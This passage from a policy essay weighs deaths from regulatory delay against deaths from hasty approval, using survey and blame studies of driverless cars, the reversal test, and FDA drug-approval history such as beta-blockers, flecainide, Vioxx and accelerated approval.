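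If people care as much about 60 strangers a delay will kill as about 60 people with names, then voters aren't callous toward statistical victims, which weakens one version of the "invisible graveyard" argument. Tabarrok's argument about officials' incentives still holds, because it depends only on nobody being able to tell which people a delay has killed. The failed replications also give critics some hope, since they suggest that good estimates of the deaths from delay might move people without any photographs. But those replications were about charitable giving, and people may react differently when deciding whom to blame.

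### How safe the public wants driverless cars to be

The public will accept driverless cars only if they are four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, according to an often-cited finding from a study in *Risk Analysis* (reported in Claims Journal, 2018). If human drivers killed 100 people a year, driverless cars could kill no more than 20 to 25. The machine in the earlier example leaves 60 people dead in total, well above that limit.

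More recent British survey answers are less demanding. In *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, Suraci, a behavioral scientist at DG Cities, describes the organization's December 2024 survey of 1,000 people. The survey compared driverless cars with a "competent and careful" human driver, the standard the British government has adopted.

| Safety of the driverless car | Share willing to use it |
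|---|---|
| Slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

Most people would therefore use a car that was only slightly safer than a good driver. That is still a stricter test than beating the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for the wide introduction of driverless cars almost doubled when people learned the cars would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than not at all. People who respond that strongly to a modest improvement can't be rejecting the machines regardless of the evidence.

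Many of them also didn't know how much harm human driving does. Crashes killed or seriously injured 29,711 people in Britain in 2023, but the average guess in the first survey was 11,402, and 92% of people guessed too low. Someone who underestimates that harm will naturally see less need to replace human drivers.

American results look harsher. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that only 11% of people would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The typical participant also believed that two-thirds of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Anyone who really drove that well would be safer driving themselves than riding in a car only 10% safer than average.

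Shariff and colleagues found that other participants also demanded a high level of safety from a human ride-hailing driver. People accepted the human more readily than the machine at the higher safety levels, but there was no clear difference at the 10% level. Prejudice against machines therefore can't explain most of the reluctance to ride in a slightly safer car. The response scale may also have raised the answers, because it ran from the safety of an average driver to no accidents at all.

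A person may also refuse to ride in a driverless taxi but be happy for others to use one, or may want a ban for reasons other than safety. According to UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*, more than 60% of Americans in a national survey would probably or definitely avoid riding in a driverless car, and about 85% expected the technology to put drivers out of work.

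### Who gets the blame for a crash

Several experiments have compared how much people blame a machine and a person for the same action. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues had British participants read about a car that illegally crossed solid white lines, for instance to avoid a pedestrian, and then had a collision or a near miss. The average blame rating was 4.54 when the car drove itself and 3.86 when a person was driving.

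The researchers expected the pattern to reverse when the car obeyed the law and stayed in its lane, because people think of machines as rule-followers, but participants again blamed the driverless car more, by 3.86 to 2.83. Omission bias can't explain this gap, since the machine got more blame than the person for holding back as well as for acting. When crossing the lines was legal, participants blamed the machine more only in urgent situations.

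Judges showed a similar double standard in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Rachlinski and Wistrich's study of 967 judges. In the first of two experiments, glare from a mirrored building caused a taxi to hit a pedestrian who was jaywalking and looking at a phone. Judges assigned 52% of the fault to the taxi's side if it was driverless, and 43% if a person was driving. The pedestrian could win compensation only if the taxi's side bore at least half the fault, and 67% of judges assigned it that much in the driverless version, compared with 51% in the human version.

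Those judges may not have been wrong. Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge that a person can crash after a moment's inattention, while a machine's failure may mean that a team of engineers didn't test it properly. It can be fair to hold the engineers to a higher standard, since they had months to prepare and a driver may have only a second to react.

In the second experiment the taxi company had accepted full responsibility, and judges only had to put a price on the pedestrian's pain and suffering. They awarded an average of $330,000 when the taxi was driverless and $256,000 when a person drove it. The injury was identical, so this gap is harder to justify. But the median award was $100,000 in both versions, so the typical judge showed no such bias. The gap in the averages came from differences among very low and very high awards.

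Other researchers have found no double standard. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) report that people blamed humans and machines equally for breaking a rule. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a 2024 paper, calls the evidence mixed and strongly dependent on context.

When a person and a machine share control of a car and both make mistakes, the person tends to get more of the blame. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers who found this, warns in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public and perhaps the courts may blame manufacturers too little, and that regulators might have to correct for it. A safety driver who rarely touches the wheel could then do more to protect the company from blame than to protect pedestrians.

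Officials have reason to fear blame for approving a driverless car. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (Pöllänen et al., 2020) surveyed 396 people about crashes between cars and pedestrians. When the car was fully autonomous, respondents put little blame on its user and a great deal on the manufacturer and the government. They blamed the government more when the crash was severe. This supports the theory about officials' incentives more directly than anything in the vaccine experiments.

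### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to look for status quo bias in an argument. Their main example was a safe method of making people more intelligent. They ask anyone who thinks this would have bad results to consider making people less intelligent instead. If that also seems bad, the person must think the present level is better than any slightly higher or lower one, and Bostrom and Ord ask for a reason to believe this. Intelligence could have settled at many levels and very few of them can be best, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were.

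People can also have more or less control over a machine. Someone who opposes removing the safety driver from a test car, but wouldn't want to add a second driver or make the first one approve every turn, should explain why one driver who only watches is the right amount of control. They could reasonably answer that the first driver catches most of the errors and a second would catch few of the rest. A company's records could show whether that was true.

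The test is more revealing for machines that already run safely alone. Airbags inflate without anyone's approval, and automatic elevators carry passengers without an operator. Few supporters of human checks would want to add a person to either. They can say that an airbag has to fire faster than anyone could approve it, and that an elevator does one simple job and has a long safety record. These are reasonable differences from a driverless taxi, but anyone who accepts an elevator without an operator because of its record should also accept a taxi without a safety driver once its record is good enough.

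The driverless taxis already carrying passengers in San Francisco are a closer comparison. Someone who wants to keep them out of another city could be asked whether San Francisco should put drivers back in. If they say yes, they pass the test, because they want the same rule whatever the current arrangement is. Otherwise, they need to point to a difference between the cities, such as snow.

Many opponents of autonomous weapons can pass in this second way. Antipersonnel mines explode when someone steps on them, without a person choosing the victim, and armies used them for decades before a 1997 treaty banned them. Anyone who supported that ban wanted to get rid of an existing weapon of this kind, so their objection to new ones is hard to attribute to a preference for the status quo.

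Bostrom and Ord accept that a preference for the status quo can be justified, writing that "in many cases, it is possible to meet the challenge" (quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test*). Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. A human check may be hard to assess with it, because removing the last person from a car isn't just a slightly larger change than removing the second-to-last. Regulators may also have adjusted the check in response to accidents, which would make it less of a coincidence if the present rule were about right.

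### The double reversal test

A defender can also answer the reversal test by pointing to the risks of a change or the cost of making it. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) notes a problem with these answers, which is that people are bad at estimating risks and tend to exaggerate the cost of changing. Bostrom and Ord therefore added a second test, which uses the attachment to the status quo against itself. For a human check in taxis, it might go like this:

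1. A city has 1,000 self-driving taxis, and the law requires a safety driver in each. Most residents oppose letting any run empty.
2. An epidemic leaves only 500 drivers able to work. To keep 1,000 taxis on the road, the city lets 500 run empty.
3. The epidemic ends and the drivers are ready to return.
4. The city must decide whether to ban empty taxis again.

If residents would not restore the ban, they should ask why they opposed taxis without drivers before the epidemic. The drivers are available again and the taxis are the same, so the main change is in which arrangement people are used to.

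But the city has also learned how 500 empty taxis behave. Residents could reasonably have opposed the change before anyone had that evidence and support it now. This would not excuse opposition in a neighboring city with similar streets, which could use the same evidence without having had an epidemic.

The city has also already been through the disruption of changing. In one version of the earlier example, 65 people died each year with a supervisor who often wrongly overruled the machine, compared with 60 with the machine alone. Suppose that removing supervisors would also cause 12 extra deaths in the first year, while police and road crews learned to deal with empty cars. Saving five lives a year would take almost two and a half years to make up for those deaths. If officials expected to replace the whole system after two years, they should keep the supervisors. A city that had already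 removed them should not bring them back, because five more people would die each year. Officials in each city would prefer the arrangement they had without being biased.

The defender still needs a realistic estimate of the harm the changeover would cause. If it would cause four deaths instead of 12, then within a year the change would have prevented at least as many deaths as it caused. Critics are right to be suspicious of a defender who mentions this harm but never tries to estimate it.

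Risk can justify the check in a similar way. If a defender fears a rare fault shared by every taxi, wanting the drivers back after a few months without incident is consistent with that fear. But the defender would have to show that the drivers offer more protection than a power to stop the whole fleet.

### Biased reasons for a true belief

Someone who fails both tests might still be right about the human check. A person might want a safety driver only because there has always been one, even if the driver prevents several deaths a year. The origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, and philosophers call the assumption that it does the genetic fallacy.

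Evidence of bias does affect how much we should infer from people holding a belief. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a check saves lives, and then learns that the public wants to keep it. If the public would want 90% of checks that save lives and only 30% of those that cost lives, its support should raise the official's estimate to 75%. If the public is so biased that it would want 90% of both kinds, its support gives the official no reason to raise or lower the estimate from 50%.

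The same reasoning applies to the critics. A company that wants to sell driverless cars, or an economist who distrusts regulation, may be inclined to believe that a safety driver leads to more deaths. This doesn't make the belief false either. To find out whether the driver helps, someone has to compare crashes with and without one.

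## What drug regulation shows about deaths from delay and deaths from haste

The "invisible graveyard" argument began with drug regulation, where economists have also tried hardest to estimate deaths from delay. Since 1938 companies have needed the FDA to review a new drug's safety before they sell it, and since 1962 they have also had to prove that it works. Slow approval has probably killed thousands of people, but the most famous estimate is much too high, and fast approval has also killed people without anyone noticing.

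### The requirement to prove that a drug works

The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in Germany in 1957 and later in more than 40 countries, where many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It left about 10,000 babies with deformed limbs and other severe birth defects. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage, and the drug never went on sale in the United States.

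Congress then passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required proof of effectiveness as well as safety. Critics point out that thalidomide's problem was safety. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the disaster and has led to six decades of lost lives.

Besides requiring proof of effectiveness, the 1962 drug law changed what happened when the FDA did nothing. Under the 1938 law an application succeeded automatically unless the agency rejected it, and under the 1962 law it fails unless the agency approves it, as CEI's *Deadly Overcaution* explains. (CEI, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, is a free-market think tank that wants to end the FDA's power to ban unapproved drugs.) Under the earlier law, a reviewer less persistent than Kelsey could have let thalidomide in by failing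 to object. Omission bias, here an official's preference for not acting, would have tended to cause wrong approvals before 1962 but has led to wrong refusals since.

The economist Sam Peltzman published a pioneering estimate of the law's cost in 1973. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, summarizes his method. Peltzman estimated that the law cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. That drop would have been good for consumers if the missing 25 were useless, so he looked for signs that the law had kept out bad drugs in particular, and found few. After the law, drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales than before, and new drugs as a whole kept their sales no better. Peltzman concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a tax of 5% to 10% on their drug purchases.

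Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, agreed that regulation did more harm than good but doubted Peltzman's method. The decline in new drugs began some months before the law took effect, and other countries had a similar decline. Companies may also have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. Peltzman had a partial answer, since the number of new American drugs fell 54% relative to the number of new British ones. Gieringer's other objection, that Peltzman measured a drug's benefits by its sales, is harder to answer because worthless patent medicines have often sold well.

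The FDA's review of older drugs also suggests that the market was bad at getting rid of useless ones. The 1962 law made the agency check whether drugs approved since 1938 worked. By 1984 it had acted on 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective, including some that doctors had been prescribing for decades.

Mulligan's paper studies two cases more recent than the 1962 law and doesn't re-estimate that law's effect, though it is often described as confirming Peltzman. One case is generic drugs, where the median application took 42 months to approve in 2015. The FDA approved about 54 generics a month in the two years before May 2017 and 73 a month in the next two, and Mulligan finds that the benefit to consumers from the extra competition outweighed the harm to innovation. This is good evidence against needless paperwork, but it is little evidence for or against requiring proof that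 a drug works, because the original version of a generic drug has already passed that test.

The other case is COVID-19 vaccines. Mulligan assumes that 500,000 Americans a year would die without a vaccine, that a vaccine would prevent 90% of those deaths, and that it is delayed by six months. On these assumptions, the delay causes 225,000 deaths, which Mulligan values at $0.47 trillion. A second method, which includes the harm from measures such as closing schools, gives between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion. The six months is an assumption that readers can adjust, not a measurement of how long the FDA held up a finished vaccine. Much of the wait in 2020 was for the trials needed to learn how well the vaccines worked.

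### The claim that 100,000 heart patients died waiting

The best-known number in this debate concerns beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Williams (2018) gives the usual version in *The Food and Drug Administration’s Invisible Victims*. European doctors were already using beta-blockers to prevent second heart attacks in the mid-1970s, while the FDA refused to approve them. When the FDA approved one in 1981, it said the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. Williams multiplies that figure by about six years to conclude that as many as 100,000 people had died waiting. CEI's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* (2010) makes the same claim in much the same words.

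The figure of 100,000 seems to be older than the calculation. Gieringer cites a *Wall Street Journal* editorial titled "100,000 Killed" from November 2, 1981. The newspaper reported the FDA's estimate for the newly approved drug, timolol, on November 27, and Gieringer gives that estimate as 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, not 17,000. The editorial may have relied on earlier work by the pharmacologist William Wardell, who estimated in *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979) that a beta-blocker called practolol would save at least 10,000 lives a year. Over ten years, that would be 100,000. But Wardell assumed that doctors would use practolol "optimally", and the drug had known toxic effects. Gieringer's list of drug disasters includes about 1,000 claims of injury from it in Britain.

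The 100,000 figure, whatever its source, depends on several assumptions, starting with the number of lives saved each year. Time's *Hope after heart attacks* reports that about 350,000 Americans survived a heart attack each year and about 10% of them died within a year, which makes 35,000 deaths. The Hospitalist's *Beta-Blockers and Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that the beta-blocker propranolol cut deaths by 26% in a large trial that ended early in 1981. If every survivor had taken it, about 9,000 fewer people would have died in the first year. To save 17,000 people a year, a drug would have had to prevent almost half of the 35,000 deaths or go on saving many people in later years.

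The estimated number of deaths depends even more on when officials should have been convinced, and most of the disagreement is about that date. The study that persuaded the FDA to approve timolol came out seven months before the approval. Counting only those seven months, Gieringer gets about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. But Wardell thought the evidence was already good in 1974, and counting from then gives 45,000 to 70,000.

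The claim also assumes that Americans had no beta-blockers, but the FDA had approved propranolol in 1968 for other heart conditions, and doctors could legally prescribe it to heart attack survivors. Gieringer admits this but says doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe a drug for an unapproved use.

Finally, the claim assumes that every suitable patient would have received the drug at once. After the 1981 trial, beta-blockers took nearly 20 years to become standard treatment. If their use had started growing in 1974 and risen steadily over 20 years until they saved 10,000 lives a year, they would have saved about 12,000 people by 1981, not 70,000. An earlier start might also have saved more people after 1981, but by then the obstacle was doctors' habits, not the FDA.

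The FDA waited because some beta-blockers seemed to cause tumors in animals, and patients would be taking them for years. The agency's commissioner, Donald Kennedy, said the delay had spared Americans "a potentially dangerous kind of exposure". Wardell replied that the danger was trivial compared with the lives the drugs would save, and for heart attack survivors he was probably right. The delay probably caused thousands of deaths, but reaching 100,000 requires a high estimate at every step.

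CEI's other examples need the same care. Its 2010 article estimates that a delay of more than three years in approving interleukin-2 for kidney cancer may have contributed to over 3,000 deaths. The estimate assumes that the drug would have "helped" 10% of the patients who died. But the benefit the article reports from trials is remission for six months or longer in 15% to 20% of patients, which is valuable but not the same as saving their lives. The drug itself killed about 5% of patients.

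### How much proof each disease calls for

Arguments about single drugs can't show how strict the FDA should be in general. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used Bayesian decision analysis to calculate the thresholds that Tabarrok relies on. They assigned each possible mistake a probability and an amount of harm to patients, then looked for the rule with the lowest average harm.

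In a simple model of drug approval, a trial has two equal groups, one taking the new drug and the other a placebo or the existing treatment. Researchers convert the difference between the groups into a score, which averages zero if the drug is useless and is higher if it works. The FDA approves the drug if its score is above a cutoff. The usual cutoff is 1.96, which a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. A lower cutoff lets in more useless drugs but rejects fewer good ones. A larger trial reduces both kinds of mistake, but takes longer and exposes more people to a drug that may not work.

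Montazerhodjat and Lo suppose that a drug is either effective or useless with side effects, and that the chance of each is 50% before the trial. They then count four kinds of harm:

- If the FDA approves a useless drug, every patient suffers its side effects. They set this harm at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 1 is death, using American data on injuries from medical treatment.
- If the FDA refuses an effective drug, every patient goes on suffering from the disease. They measure the disease's severity by adding its deaths to the years that people live with disability because of it, and dividing by the number of people who have it or died of it.
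- While a trial of a useless drug is running, the patients who take it suffer the side effects.
- While a trial of an effective drug is running, everyone with the disease has to wait. Each additional patient per group adds 0.004% of the harm of refusing the drug altogether.

If *N* people have the disease, *n* patients are in each group, *s* is the severity, *α* is the chance that a useless drug passes and *β* is the chance that an effective one fails, the average harm is:

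½ × (0.07*Nα* + 0.07*n*) + ½ × (*sNβ* + 0.00004*nsN*)

They then find the trial size and cutoff that make this as small as possible. For a trial of a given size, the best cutoff is *d*/2 − ln(*R*)/*d*, where *d* is the average score of an effective drug and *R* is how many times worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong approval. If the two mistakes are equally bad, ln(*R*) is zero and the best cutoff is halfway between the average scores of a useless drug and an effective one. The worse a wrong refusal is compared with a wrong approval, the lower the cutoff should be.

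With the severity of pancreatic cancer set at 0.71, wrongly refusing a drug is about ten times as bad as wrongly approving one. The formula then gives a best cutoff of 0.587, which a useless drug has a 27.9% chance of passing.

| Harm, in units where 1 is a death | Usual 2.5% threshold, 1,345 patients per group | Best threshold of 27.9%, 1,027 patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drug: wrong approval | 40 | 442 |
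| Useless drug: harm during the trial | 94 | 72 |
| Effective drug: wrong refusal | 1,610 | 199 |
| Effective drug: waiting for the trial | 866 | 661 |
| **Average, if both are equally likely** | **1,305** | **687** |

The looser rule causes eleven times as much harm from wrong approvals, but it roughly halves total harm because it almost never rejects a drug that works.

The best threshold is very different for other diseases.

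| Disease | Severity | American patients | Best trial size, per group | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 23,000 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 78,000 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 185,000 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 23.7 million | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 3.7 million | 2,414 | 1.2% |

Tabarrok, writing for FEE, concludes from these results that the FDA is "far too conservative". Montazerhodjat and Lo write that calling regulators too cautious or too lax without specifying the burden of the disease is "uninformed and vacuous". Their full results support this, since the usual 2.5% is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases they studied and too lax for the other five. Those five, which include diabetes and chronic lung disease, account for about three-quarters of all the cases. The 25 diseases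 are among the leading causes of early death, so a list of milder illnesses would probably contain many more for which 2.5% is too lax.

Even prostate cancer may be too broad a category for a single threshold. The severity of 0.05 is an average over everyone with the disease, including many men it will never kill. For a man with an advanced case, the right threshold would be much closer to the one for pancreatic cancer. Tabarrok makes a similar point about patients whose illness is worse than average, and uses it to argue that the FDA should inform people about drugs instead of banning them.

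The results also depend heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. If that chance were 60% instead of 50% for pancreatic cancer drugs, the best threshold would rise to 51.2%, so more than half of all useless drugs would pass. At 30%, the formula gives a threshold of about 11%. Montazerhodjat and Lo think the FDA should use the best available estimate, since it sees more unpublished research than anyone else.

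Tabarrok adds that cheaper trials and easier approval would encourage companies to develop more drugs, so strict rules do more harm than the model includes. That is true, but easier approval would also encourage companies to test drugs that they don't expect to work. If half the drugs tested worked, 22% of those approved under the 27.9% threshold would be useless, compared with about 3% under the usual rule. If companies tested more weak candidates and only one in five worked, those figures would rise to 53% and 10%. The FDA could respond by tightening the threshold, but only if it noticed that a smaller share of candidates worked.

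### Deaths from wrong approvals

The model counts harm to both groups of victims, but most popular comparisons count the two groups differently. Gieringer, for example, used death rates and conversations with medical experts to estimate that delaying new drugs by one year would cause 37,000 to 76,000 American deaths a decade. He then compared this with the casualties from bad drugs that newspapers and medical journals around the world had reported since 1950. The three largest disasters involved thalidomide; a type of asthma inhaler, which killed about 3,500 people; and the drug clioquinol, which caused an outbreak of nerve damage in Japan that killed about 500 people and injured thousands more. So he estimated deaths from delay statistically, but counted deaths from bad drugs only if somebody had noticed them.

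People noticed that thalidomide was harmful because the injury it caused was rare and obvious. Doctors who had hardly ever seen a baby with malformed limbs suddenly saw several, and they asked what the mothers had taken. A drug that causes a common kind of death is much harder to detect.

The heart drug flecainide came on the American market in 1986, the year after Gieringer's article, and a similar drug, encainide, followed in 1987. Many people who have survived a heart attack have extra heartbeats, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Both drugs suppress the extra beats, so many doctors assumed that they also prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on 1,498 survivors whose extra beats had responded to treatment. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of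 the 743 taking a placebo, a difference of 48 deaths per 1,000 patients.

No doctor could have seen this in their own patients, because when a heart attack survivor dies suddenly, the obvious explanation is the heart disease. Like people who die waiting for a cure, the people killed by these drugs were statistical victims, and their deaths stayed invisible until researchers compared similar patients with and without the drugs.

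The deaths were not visible even in national statistics. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide* found that the American death rate from coronary disease fell in a straight line from 1982 to 1991, with no change as sales of the drugs rose and then collapsed. This is also a reason to think that critics of hasty approval, like critics of delay, have a famous number that is probably too high. The journalist Thomas Moore put the death toll at more than 50,000 in *Deadly Medicine* (1995). If most of those deaths had come in the three years before CAST reported, they would have added almost seven deaths per 100,000 people a year to a rate of about 126, which should have been noticeable. A toll of 3,000 deaths a year would have added just over one per 100,000, too few to notice.

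CAST also weakens one of Wardell's complaints about delay. In 1979 he listed heart-rhythm drugs among the treatments that Americans were missing, because the FDA had approved only two of them from 1962 to 1975. He considered this a loss, since irregular heart rhythms often kill. CAST didn't test the drugs he had in mind, but it showed that a drug can correct the rhythm and still kill the patient. A reliable estimate of lives lost to delay therefore requires good evidence that the drug saves lives.

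Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999, is a more recent case. In a trial published in 2000, patients taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those taking an older painkiller, but Merck argued that the older drug was protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial comparing it with a placebo found about twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Most of those patients could never know whether Vioxx had caused their disease. Many sued anyway after the withdrawal, and in 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion. That year, CEI found that 80% of the orthopedic surgeons it surveyed wanted Vioxx back on the market.

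Beta-blockers themselves may have caused deaths in a different group of patients. Hawkes (2013), in *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths*, reports an estimate from Imperial College London researchers that up to 10,000 people in Britain may have died because doctors gave them beta-blockers to protect the heart during surgery. The doctors were following a guideline that relied heavily on a trial led by a researcher whose work was later discredited. The case shows that a drug that saves one group of patients can kill another when the evidence is bad, though the FDA's approval process was not involved.

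These cases limit the argument about officials' incentives. An official who approves another thalidomide can expect blame, but one who approves another flecainide may escape it unless a large trial reveals the harm. Some machines could also do hidden harm. People notice when a driverless car hits a pedestrian, but if software gave doctors slightly worse advice, the extra deaths would look like deaths from ordinary illness.

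### Whether mistakes get corrected

If Tabarrok is right that wrong approvals get corrected and wrong refusals almost never do, the FDA should lean toward approving drugs.

Flecainide and encainide fit the claim fairly well, because sales of this type of drug fell by 75% after CAST. But that correction came only because the US government paid for the trial. Vioxx stayed on sale for five years, and the trial that ended its use was designed to test whether it prevented growths in the colon. The 1,051 ineffective products in the FDA's review of older drugs had stayed on sale until Congress ordered a check.

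The best test of the claim is accelerated approval, a program that began in 1992 and has a built-in way to correct mistakes. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, and the company must then run another trial to show that patients live longer or better. In a 2024 article in *JAMA*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs approved this way from 2013 to 2017. By the time of the study, only 20 had shown longer survival or better quality of life. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved after a median of more than six years. The FDA had made the other 29 approvals permanent, at least nine of them without such proof, though those drugs may still help patients.

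Withdrawing a drug can take years, even after a trial shows that it doesn't work. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The follow-up trial showed in 2019 that it didn't work, and the agency proposed withdrawing it in 2020. The company resisted, and Makena stayed on the market until 2023. By then, Congress had passed a law that lets the FDA require companies to start the follow-up trial before approval.

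Tabarrok's claim about wrong refusals is also too strong. The United States eventually approved the drugs in Wardell's own examples. It was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania and the 106th to approve the antibacterial drug co-trimoxazole. Foreign doctors had kept using the drugs, so there was evidence that the FDA was wrong. CEI describes how the agency never approved levamisole as a treatment for worms when its maker applied in the 1970s. The FDA approved it for colon cancer in 1990, after it showed promise against the disease. Levamisole left the American market ten years later because of its side effects and because better drugs had arrived, so the regulator changed course twice. The FDA eventually approved even thalidomide, in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and later for a type of blood cancer.

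His argument is stronger for drugs that no country approves, and the same problem affects research that never starts. Wardell describes how, in 1969, an FDA officer blocked a company's study of whether aspirin could prevent second heart attacks. The company dropped the project, and the government didn't begin its own study until five years later. Aspirin was widely available, so someone else could study it. If it had been a new drug owned by one company, there might have been no second study.

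Wrong approvals and wrong refusals differ less than Tabarrok suggests. A wrong approval comes to light quickly if the harm is unusual or if somebody compares similar patients with and without the drug, and a wrong refusal comes to light if another country allows the drug. A cautious country can also learn of a drug's dangers from harm abroad, as the United States did when thalidomide caused birth defects in other countries' children. According to Gieringer, 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal these defects, so more laboratory tests might not have warned the FDA.

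### The push for faster approval

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has accepted deadlines for its decisions. Mulligan cites research by Tomas Philipson and colleagues that found large benefits to consumers from this arrangement and little loss of safety. But in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that the odds of a safety problem later forcing a drug off the market were about 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times.

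That figure is uncertain, because few drugs are withdrawn, and the study's range ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. But a larger analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues in 2012 again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems. The two findings are compatible, because hiring more reviewers can make approval faster without making it worse, while a fixed date can push reviewers to decide before they have finished.

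In June 2025, the FDA announced a program that gives selected companies a priority voucher and aims to cut the final review from 10–12 months to one or two months. Patients gain if the time saved had been spent waiting in a queue, but if reviewers had been using it to look for problems, the 2008 study suggests that they could miss some.

The dispute over Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease in boys, shows how hard it can be to choose between delay and haste. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023 and widened its use in 2024, although the therapy had missed the main goal of its follow-up trial. In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. The agency asked the company to stop shipments that July, and families protested that their sons were losing muscle they would never get back. Within days the FDA let treatment resume for boys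 who could still walk. The victims of haste and the victims of delay were both visible in this case, because the disease is rare and its patients are well organized, as people with AIDS were in the 1980s.

The FDA is also changing how much proof it asks for. It had long interpreted the 1962 law as requiring two successful trials. Wardell thought this could be cruel, and cited a drug that, in a single study, cut the death rate from a brain infection from 70% to less than 30%. A second trial would have meant giving some patients a placebo and letting them die to confirm what doctors already knew, so the FDA found a way around its own rule. Since 1997 the law has allowed one trial with supporting evidence, and in February 2026 the agency's leaders announced that this would become the normal standard.

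Requiring one trial instead of two makes a useless drug 40 times as likely to pass, because its chance is one in 40 (2.5%) with one trial and one in 1,600 (2.5% of 2.5%) with two. Montazerhodjat and Lo compared their results with the threshold for a single trial, so their finding that the FDA was too lax about prostate cancer applied only where one trial was enough. Where the agency insisted on two, it was far stricter than they recommended for any disease on their list. With one trial as the norm, 2.5% better describes what the FDA does, and their table suggests that this is still too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for diabetes.

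In January 2026 the FDA also published draft guidance on using Bayesian methods in drug trials. Its medical device division has used these methods for years. The guidance mainly covers how companies can combine a trial's results with earlier evidence, for example by using results from adults when testing a drug in children. That could make trials smaller and faster without lowering the standard of proof, as long as the earlier evidence is sound. Montazerhodjat and Lo want the FDA to go further and set the standard of proof according to how deadly the disease is. They suggest that a board of patients, doctors and others advise the agency on how bad each kind of mistake would be, while FDA officials still make the final decision.

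## What is known about the cost of delay for driverless cars and weapons

Economists had to estimate years afterwards how many deaths slow drug approval caused, often with evidence from other countries. Driverless cars are easier to study because they now share the streets of several American cities with human drivers. Driverless cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but they haven't driven enough miles to show how many deaths they prevent. There appears to be no comparable public record for autonomous weapons.

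### A forecast from 2017

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at RAND, estimated how many lives could be lost by keeping driverless cars off the market until they were almost perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios.

| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
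| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars do 80% of US driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In one comparison, waiting to release driverless cars led to 520,000 more deaths. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios and found that early release saved more lives than waiting in all of them over the long run and in most of them over the short run.

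The number of lives driverless cars would save in a year is roughly the number of road deaths that would otherwise occur, multiplied by the cars' share of miles driven and by how much safer they are than human drivers. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars did 5% of the driving and were 10% safer than people, they would save about 185 lives a year. If they did 80% of it and were 90% safer, they would save about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit comes later, when the cars are common and much safer, so releasing barely safer cars helps mainly by bringing that time forward.

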